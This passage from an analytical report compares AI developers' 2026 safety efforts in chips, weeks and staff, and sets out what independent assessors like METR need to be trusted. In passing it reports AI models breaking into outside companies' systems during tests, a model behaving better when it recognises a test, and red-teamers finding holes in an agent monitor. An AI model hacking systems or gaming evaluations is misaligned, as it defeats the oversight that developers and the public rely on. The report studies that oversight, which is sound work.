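- the advantage it gives up to rivals
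- the change from its baseline, or how much more it does than it used to do or had planned to do

Four invented developers show how each meaning can produce a different winner.

| Developer | Chips in all | Chips for safety | Share for safety | Share a year earlier | Weeks lost to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| Q | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10% | 9% | 1 |
| R | 500,000 | 20,000 | 4% | 3% | 5 |
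| S | 300,000 | 15,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 2 |

P spends the most, Q spends the largest share, R loses the most ground and S has increased its share the most, so each could truthfully advertise itself as the leader.

Total resources are the measure to use for how much safety research the world is getting. Shares are better for judging a company's priorities, because a small company can't match a large one's total. Lost advantage is closest to the everyday idea of sacrifice, and the change from the baseline shows whether an announcement altered anything.

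Developers differ enough in size that it matters whether an assessor compares the share of compute they give to safety or the amount. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic probably had 1 million or more and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. If OpenAI gave 5% of its compute to safety, Anthropic would have to give up to 8.5% to match the amount, and xAI 12–14%.

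The gap is similar in money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the 5–10% that Mark Chen said OpenAI had moved to safety is a share of all its compute, it is worth $2.5–5 billion a year. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would have to put 14–28% of this spending toward safety to match OpenAI's sum, though the share would be somewhat lower because its spending is rising quickly.

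### How climate policy compares unlike pledges

Governments have worked on a similar problem in climate policy for much longer. The Bali Action Plan of 2007, which set the terms for a round of United Nations climate talks, called for "comparability of efforts" among developed countries, allowing for their national circumstances. *Comparability of Developed Country Mitigation Efforts* (2009), from the American climate policy institute C2ES, points out that some of these circumstances, such as population and GDP, are easy to quantify, while others, such as geography and economic structure, are not.

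Countries also state their pledges in different forms. *The Road to Paris and Beyond* (Aldy and Pizer, 2015) lists emissions targets relative to 1990 or 2005 levels, reductions in the ratio of emissions to GDP, cuts relative to forecast emissions without new policies, and goals for renewable power or planting forests. Analysts can convert many of these into tonnes of carbon dioxide. In the invented example below, each country emitted 100 units in the base year.

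| Pledge | Emissions without the pledge | Emissions with the pledge | Reduction due to the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% below the base year | 88 | 90 | None |
| 20% less per unit of GDP, while GDP grows by 50% | 140 | 120 | 14% |
| 30% below the forecast | 160 | 112 | 30% |

The first country's emissions would have fallen further without its pledge, perhaps because old factories were closing anyway. It still seems the most ambitious, because no other country's emissions will fall below the base year. The third country's emissions will rise by 12%, yet it makes the largest cut from its baseline. That baseline is a forecast, and a government that wants to look ambitious has a reason to forecast high.

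*Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts Across Countries* (Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto, 2017) sets out principles for designing informative metrics and a template for applying them, both when countries make pledges and after they have acted. It then gives preliminary assessments of China, the European Union, Russia and the United States using emissions, price and cost metrics.

Each kind of metric has a gap that another can partly fill. Emissions are the easiest to measure, but they also fall in a recession without any effort. A carbon price shows what a country charges for emitting another tonne, but it misses regulations and reveals little if half the economy is exempt. Cost as a share of GDP comes closest to measuring sacrifice, but it can't be observed directly, so economists have to model what the economy would have done otherwise. An ideal metric would cover everything a country does, rest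 on figures that outsiders can check, and apply to every country. None of the three does all of this, which is a good reason to publish several side by side.

The demand for such comparisons arises in the same way in both fields. Aldy and colleagues expect that once each country sets its own pledge, people will ask whether peer countries are making comparable efforts. OpenAI complained in its statement of 30 November that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

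The analogy with climate pledges fails because AI risk has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever someone emits it, so avoiding one in China does as much good as avoiding one in France. A week's delay in AI development may prevent a disaster at one company and achieve nothing at another, and nobody knows how many weeks of delay would do as much good as one good monitoring system. Climate analysts can convert a pledge into tonnes and then argue about how hard it was to make. An assessor of AI pledges can at best convert them into a common unit of cost, which doesn't show how much good they do.

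### Converting the 2026 pledges into weeks

Effort could be measured in weeks of lost progress, meaning how much later a developer reaches a given level of ability because of a safety measure. By the simplest conversion, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is 11.5% of a year. But Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports a footnote in which Amodei said that continuing smaller-scale work will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

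"Part, but by no means all" has no exact value, so the conversion here assumes that a developer that pauses a kind of training loses between a quarter and three quarters of that time. Growth in computing power provides a rough check. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's probably faster. At fourfold growth, a run that starts six weeks late could use 17% more chips. A run that would have taken 16 weeks would then take less than 14, so the company would lose about 3.6 of the six weeks, or 61%.

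Anthropic's earlier suspension of training also counts as effort. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the suspension followed two incidents reported in late July and lasted "several weeks", which appears in the table below as an assumed three to six weeks.

Anthropic waits 14 days for each frontier model it trains, which comes to 14 days a year with one model and 56 with four. Capability research continues with the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. If the new model makes research 20% faster, each wait sets research back by 14 × (1 − 1/1.2), or about 2.3 days. The table is based on two to four models a year and a speed-up of 10–50%.

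The compute that OpenAI moved to safety takes a different calculation. If a company takes a share s away from capability work, that work has only 1 − s of the compute it would have had. It catches up when total compute has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − s). With fourfold annual growth:

weeks lost = 52 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln 4

The formula gives a loss of 1.9 weeks for 5% of compute and 4.0 weeks for 10%. The loss could be zero if the chips would otherwise have been idle. But if research uses half of OpenAI's compute and the full 10% came out of capability research, that work lost at least 20% of its chips, which set it back about 8.4 weeks. The formula also treats compute as the only limit on progress, although a shortage of good ideas or staff can matter as much.

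| Measure | Assumption | Weeks of progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summer pause | 3–6 weeks | 0.8–4.5 |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | 6–13 weeks | 1.5–9.8 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, over one year | 2–4 models, 10–50% speed-up | 0.4–2.7 |
| **Anthropic, total** | | **2.6–16.9** |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | 0.5–1.5 |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | 5 weeks, up to the September pause | 1.3–3.8 |
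| OpenAI's September pause | 3 days to 10 weeks | 0.1–7.5 |
| OpenAI's compute moved to safety | 5–10%, displacing anything from idle chips to research | 0–8.4 |
| **OpenAI, total** | | **1.9–21.1** |

(The totals come from the unrounded figures.)

Anthropic's range lies inside OpenAI's, so the conversion can't rank the two companies. The ranges also overstate effort in one respect, because adding the rows assumes that the weeks lost to different measures never overlap. OpenAI's range is wider mainly because it has not published the length of its September pause or what the compute it moved had been used for. Disclosing both would remove most of that width, and one company might then rank higher.

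The table leaves out releases that the companies held back, which lost them more in revenue and reputation than in research time. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic made its largest sacrifice of the year long before the November essay. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

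### Three hundred people out of 5,300

Anthropic's staff transfers are harder to convert into weeks, but its prospectus gives some of the information needed to calculate them as a share of its workforce. The company had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

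Nolan reported on 2 September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Given the dates, the more than 100 people whom Amodei described as still moving on 30 November are probably not among them, so at least 250 people have probably moved or are moving. The "dozens" who moved earlier are likely a separate group, because most of them came from teams that train and run models, not from product teams. Including them brings the total closer to 300.

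That is 4.7–5.7% of all employees. The share of technical staff is higher, but their number is not public. If they make up 40–70% of the workforce, the share is roughly 7–14%. The similarity between these figures and OpenAI's 5–10% of compute is weak evidence of equal effort, because taking 5% of a company's chips from its least urgent jobs could disrupt it much less than reassigning 5% of its staff, if those people design its training runs.

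Hiring can also fill the gap quickly. Anthropic added an average of about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so 250–300 transfers equal five or six weeks of hiring. New recruits can't immediately replace senior researchers, but they make it less likely that the capability teams shrank.

Headcount may be becoming a less useful measure of effort. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but if AI does most of the work, the chips assigned to a team may matter more than its headcount.

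### Is six weeks a long time?

WPXI reported Amodei's argument that six weeks is "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On this view, six weeks should be measured as a share of the lead rather than of a year. It is 46% of a three-month lead, and 12–23% of a lead of six to 12 months.

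The pace of development supports his argument. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks in late 2026 therefore brings about as much improvement as 12 weeks at the 2025 pace.

His argument has two weak points. It relies on his own estimate of the gap between companies, and that gap varies with the task and with whether one compares released or internal models. It also assumes that rivals keep going. OpenAI paused training in September, and if that pause set it back four weeks while Anthropic's delay sets it back six, Anthropic has lost only two weeks to OpenAI. If effort is measured by lost advantage, a company's effort shrinks whenever a competitor is careful too, even though the company has given up just as much. Lost advantage is therefore a poor measure for rewarding the cooperation both companies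 say they want.

Critics point out that Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn. This is good evidence that the delay had no immediate commercial cost, but weak evidence about its eventual cost. Any loss would come in 2027, if a rival releases a better model while Anthropic's is still in training.

The share price seems to support the critics. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not regard the six weeks as a cost. But it also notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

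The price had also swung widely before the essay. According to Profile, the shares were sold to investors at $83, rose by more than a third on their first day and fell to $73.85 on 25 November. They must have closed at $91.88 on the last trading day before the essay, so they had risen 24% from that low, more than they rose on 30 November.

Analysts usually estimate an announcement's effect by comparing a share's movement with what the wider market and the share's own history would predict. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only seven days, so they had almost no history. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier, so the share price may already have reflected some of its cost. The essay contained other news too, including proposals for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors. Investors might have expected the delay to cost billions and still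 have bought shares because they thought such laws would be worth more to the company.

Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it does not, and at others it had little choice. The prospectus gives the sceptics some support. On thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors it would not pace the frontier alone and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Neither Amodei's claim nor the prospectus should settle the matter, because a company has reasons to sound generous when seeking new laws and cautious about spending when selling shares.

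### Developers that announced no comparable figure

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI announced nothing in 2026 that resembles a six-week delay or a 5–10% share of compute. They may have made no effort, made one earlier, or made one without announcing it.

Anthropic's conduct shows how misleading a developer's silence can be. In mid-August it argued that its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Days later OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios reporters wrote that OpenAI had "blink[ed] first". But around the start of September Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks after the incidents of late July, so the pause was probably under way when the company made that argument. An assessor who ranked the companies on 18 August would have put OpenAI clearly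 ahead and had to revise the ranking two weeks later.

**Google DeepMind.** Some of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which more than 1,100 staff at four companies asked the American government to help build a way to slow AI development. Nolan reports corporate endorsements only from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has also been slow to disclose bad news. Its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, and KTVU reports that Google revealed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. It is therefore plausible that Google is silent about its effort because it discloses less in general, though a company that conceals failures may not be concealing successes.

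**Meta** employees also signed the letter, and the company disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. Some evidence suggests Meta was speeding up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with OpenAI that month, and Epoch AI describes it as spending heavily to catch up and promising its AI researchers "industry-leading levels of compute." Meta would also get little credit under a measure based on lost advantage, even for a long pause, because a company that is behind has less of a lead to give up.

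xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, along with part of a second one. Colossus 1 has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips, or 43–50% of xAI's estimated total at the end of 2025. A ranking based only on the share of compute each developer withdrew from its own models would put xAI far ahead of OpenAI, whose share is 5–10%. But xAI did this for rent of up to $15 billion a year, while planning a major expansion elsewhere. Anthropic gained the use of the chips, so the industry as a whole did not slow down.

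The fairest entry for a developer that has disclosed nothing is a range starting at zero, marked "not disclosed". The assessor should then ask the company a narrow question, such as whether it stopped any training run for safety reasons in 2026 and for how long. A refusal to answer is better evidence than the absence of a press release, because the company has chosen not to answer a specific question.

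Treating silence as neutral indefinitely would reward companies with little to report. Suppose five developers give 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their compute to safety, and readers assume that any silent developer gives the average, 6%. The developers at 8% and 10% gain by publishing. Once they do, the average of the remaining three is 4%, so the one at 6% publishes too, followed by the one at 4%. Only the developer at 2% is still silent, and readers can infer that its share is low.

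This reasoning works if companies lose little by publishing and can't easily lie, but neither condition quite holds for AI. Competitors can learn something about a company's plans from its compute share, and outsiders can't easily check the figure. A low figure is therefore only one possible reason for silence, though silence becomes stronger evidence of a low figure as more companies publish on the same terms. Compulsory reports would help, but thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find difficult to game.

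### Large changes from a poor start

Companies that were careless can easily show a large improvement. In the invented example, developer S increased the share it spends on safety tenfold but still spends a smaller share than developer P, which kept its share the same.

Some of the 2026 measures were partly efforts to close existing gaps. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover all training and inference in which models used tools. The overhead it later reported comes partly from closing that gap. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. A developer that had already taken such steps in 2024 would have had nothing to announce in 2026 and would have looked less active than either company.

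An assessor can avoid rewarding a developer for a poor start by publishing the level and the change together. Readers learn much more from "from 0.5% to 5%" than from "ten times as much", because they can see both where the developer stands now and whether its recent promises made a difference.

### Effort is not safety

A company can make a large sacrifice and achieve very little. It could delay training for six weeks, lose a product launch, and resume with the same flaws in its network. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that companies needed to use the time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

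Safety measures that take little effort can achieve a great deal. Blocking outbound internet traffic is far easier for a developer than postponing a frontier model, and it closes a route that several models had used to reach other companies' systems. The developer's engineers could spend a year on a more sophisticated defence that stops fewer attacks.

A more competent developer can score worse on measures of effort. Suppose two developers must show that their agents can't leave a test environment. One isolated its systems years ago and passes in two weeks, while the other takes ten. The slower company has spent five times as long, but it started out less safe and may end up no safer than the other. For this reason, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, not a fixed delay, The Next Web reports.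 On her view, the best question about Anthropic's six weeks is which tests the company can pass in January that it could not pass in November.

Still, effort is evidence of a company's priorities, and priorities matter because outsiders can't watch most decisions. Any developer can easily publish a principle, whether or not it intends to follow it. Giving up a month's lead is a large sacrifice, so a company that cares little about safety is less likely to do it. If a test result is ambiguous next year, the company that has already accepted such a loss seems more likely to accept another.

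An assessor can infer more about a company's effort from a sacrifice the company was free not to make. Anthropic's delay to pretraining, which no incident or rule forced on it, is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, though public pressure on every developer was intense by then. The evidence also goes out of date. OpenAI promised a fifth of its secured compute to superalignment in 2023, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but neither commitment lasted in its original form.

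## What does an assessor need in order to be believed?

An outsider who could read a developer's records would be able to fill many of the gaps in the public evidence, such as the original start date of Anthropic's training run or the length of OpenAI's September pause. The public would then have to trust the outsider instead of the company. Eight conditions make that trust reasonable, and each prevents a particular failure:

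1. The company neither pays the assessor nor chooses it. A company that does both can hire someone lenient and drop anyone who is strict.
2. The assessor can read records and talk to staff in private. Otherwise it hears only what managers want it to hear.
3. The assessor is competent. An accountant could confirm that a safety test took place without noticing that the model had recognised the test and behaved unusually well.
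4. The assessor fixes its method in advance, so that it can't try several analyses and publish the one that it or the company likes best.
5. The assessor is free to publish. If a company commissions ten reviews and vetoes the four critical ones, the public sees six favourable reviews and has no reason to suspect the rest.
6. The assessor discloses what it had to leave out. Otherwise readers will mistake part of the evidence for all of it.
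7. The company can correct facts but not findings. It should be able to point out that a test ran in June and not July, but not to change "inadequate" to "improving".
8. Someone outside both organisations hears complaints. Without such a person, a company that considers the assessor unfair, or an employee who suffers for giving evidence, can only go to the press or to court.

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of these conditions because the non-profit worked there under several sets of terms within a few months.

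### The October review

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason for thinking the risk is low becomes weaker as models become more capable.

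They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Reviewers can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Someone who recorded only whether METR agreed with each conclusion would count two passes and miss the main criticism.

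The terms of the October review were poor. METR worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter any conclusion. Anthropic therefore behaved as if it could correct facts but not findings, although it had reserved much more power. The published review is very critical, which is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to tolerate criticism on this occasion. A veto could still deter a reviewer who expects the next finding to be worse.

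Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version of the risk report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful expert with only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

### Two and a half people for eleven weeks

METR's larger study was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

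METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

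METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration also depended on how it did the analysis, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices. An assessor who picked one of these figures after seeing the results could have reported that Anthropic had barely accelerated, or that its pace had almost tripled. METR published the whole range, which protects readers even if an assessor has not fixed every choice in advance. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

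METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so without its help the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

The interviews alone would have given a very different impression. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that gain had applied to the work that limits progress, the models should have improved far more than twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or most of the extra work was not the kind that limits progress. An assessor therefore needs access to data as well as to people.

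### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by reporting that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

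The redactions affected some of the most important findings. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but Anthropic removed the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers can check some of the reasoning about how fast Anthropic has been moving, but largely have to trust METR on whether it will keep accelerating.

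Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

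Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had made the case for publishing more in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to use evaluators who are friendly to them. She also thinks competitors need the details, because public documents are the main way they learn about one another's safety work.

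McCandlish has a strong argument for withholding a training technique, but it is weaker for withholding evidence that shows how sure METR should be without revealing how the technique works. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is such evidence. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting a second evaluator, perhaps a government institute, read the unredacted evidence and state whether it agrees with METR. It could also release the evidence after a year, when most of it would be of little use to competitors.

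Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately, so that readers knew which parts they could check.

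A company can also publish its own figures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a study of its own acceleration later in November, which contained richer data than METR's and found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Outsiders can examine OpenAI's reasoning more closely than METR's, but OpenAI chose what to measure and publish, whereas METR chose its own analysis. Neither study is clearly more credible, and a difference between their results is not good evidence that the two companies are accelerating at different rates.

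### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report also shows how far a public version can differ from a private one without either being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the published text described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

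The difference matters because Anthropic had used a doubling of the rate of progress to define one of its capability thresholds. A gap of 0.03 is meaningless here because METR's confidence interval for the benchmark scores is more than 40 times as wide. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outsider reading the public version could not have known how close the decision was.

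### How independent is METR?

METR meets the condition about payment better than most auditors. Donations fund it, although companies also give it access and free use of their models. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any one developer.

METR's dependence on companies for access is a bigger problem. A company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement, and METR could then no longer do its most important work. Mother Jones points out that access is at the companies' discretion and that the arrangement falls far short of the standards for bank examiners, the comparison Anthropic makes. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. METR therefore meets only half of the first condition.

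Job offers and personal relationships also put pressure on assessors. Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the November study during the project. The researcher declined, METR disclosed the offer, and its updated policy would now require that person to withdraw from the work. METR also reported that no employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but acknowledged in May that some staff had "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. That is a reason for her not to assess OpenAI on METR's behalf, and METR could give such work to her colleagues instead.

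Disclosure doesn't make working for a developer less attractive. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary for an American professor in comparable fields. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who saw a possible strength in California's decision to let companies write their own frameworks, has since joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for such a job may soften a report without any manager asking. Barring evaluators from working for a company for a year after assessing it would help, but it would make it harder for METR to recruit people with the right skills.

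Some evidence suggests that these pressures did not determine METR's results. METR published severe criticism in October. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the November study contradicted the team's expectations. But independence from companies doesn't make an assessor neutral, because donors who fear AI might also reward alarming findings.

### Evaluators inside the company

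In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI developers, and OpenAI promised that month to introduce a similar arrangement. The November study was separate and had begun earlier. Anthropic announced the first embedded team on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which carried the announcement, also lists what Anthropic thinks evaluators need, including the expertise to understand how tests can go wrong and no shares in the company they assess.

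Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The table compares these terms with those of the two earlier projects.

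| Project | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| October review | The internal version of one risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| November study | Internal data and about 15 interviewees | Any non-public information |
| Embedded team | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Information in narrowly defined categories |

The embedded team has much better terms. Anthropic cannot veto its findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the withheld information. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the negotiations seem to have helped. The announced terms still provide no independent route for complaints, so METR cannot appeal a redaction to anyone who could overrule Anthropic.

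Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could become a serious limitation because many monitoring systems read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. If a developer changed the architecture so that more of the reasoning happened in numbers nobody can interpret, these systems would become less useful, and an evaluator who couldn't see the design might learn this late.

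Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Readers told that a company "works with independent evaluators" therefore need to know what those evaluators can see and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

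OpenAI has also let outsiders test its systems. Over three weeks, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. METR reported in October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. In March, it had published a report on a similar exercise at Anthropic. These projects were narrower than an embedded assessment, but they produced findings about whether a safeguard works, which an assessor can't get by reading a policy.

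Six evaluators may be too few to assess Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His reason was that large banks get teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September, or almost 900 for each evaluator.

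Krell's criticism is strongest for rare events. Suppose 1% of the jobs run during Anthropic's 14-day wait break the company's rule. An evaluator who reads a random sample of 300 jobs has a 95% chance of finding a violation, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If one job in 100,000 breaks the rule, the same sample has a 0.3% chance of containing a violation. A small team can therefore find out whether a company usually follows a rule, but it needs automated searches to find a single disastrous exception.

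The sample also has to come from a complete list. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it had checked its records again because it needed to show them to an outsider.

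Developers have one good reason to limit access, since every evaluator is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to a developer's secrets should have to meet security standards similar to the developer's.

### Can staff talk to assessors?

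Access to records is of limited use if employees are afraid to explain them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said its investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

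The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts differ more about motive than about events. OpenAI may have had a legitimate rule about which information could leave the company, and Korbak may have reasonably thought his work with METR allowed him to share the information. To decide between them, an outsider would need the policy as it stood before the dispute, a description of what the researchers shared, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. OpenAI could show these to an independent lawyer without publishing them.

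The dismissals can make assessments less reliable even if OpenAI was right. An employee who isn't sure what they may tell an assessor will probably say much less than is allowed, and the assessor can't easily tell whether the employee is being cautious or has no problems to report. Five days after the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about limits on access. A company could also give employees a written list of what they may tell an assessor and promise that anything on it is safe to discuss.

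David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in the same week. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that AI companies aren't "being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy has to include their culture as well as rules and laws. His opinion doesn't settle the dispute over the dismissals, but outsiders rely heavily on these reports, so an assessor should want to ask him what he left out and why.

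### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could make outside assessment normal for the largest American developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and provides for four layers of control. Anthropic describes its part as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

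Reuters reported the timetable on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have a standard to be audited against. A contract signed in December must either leave the standard blank or let the company propose one. A company could also choose an auditor whose expertise suits the standard it prefers, then argue that switching auditors would be too disruptive. It would be better to sign short contracts in December and renew them only once the standards exist.

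Several other questions remain open:

- Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss it?
- Which qualifications must it have?
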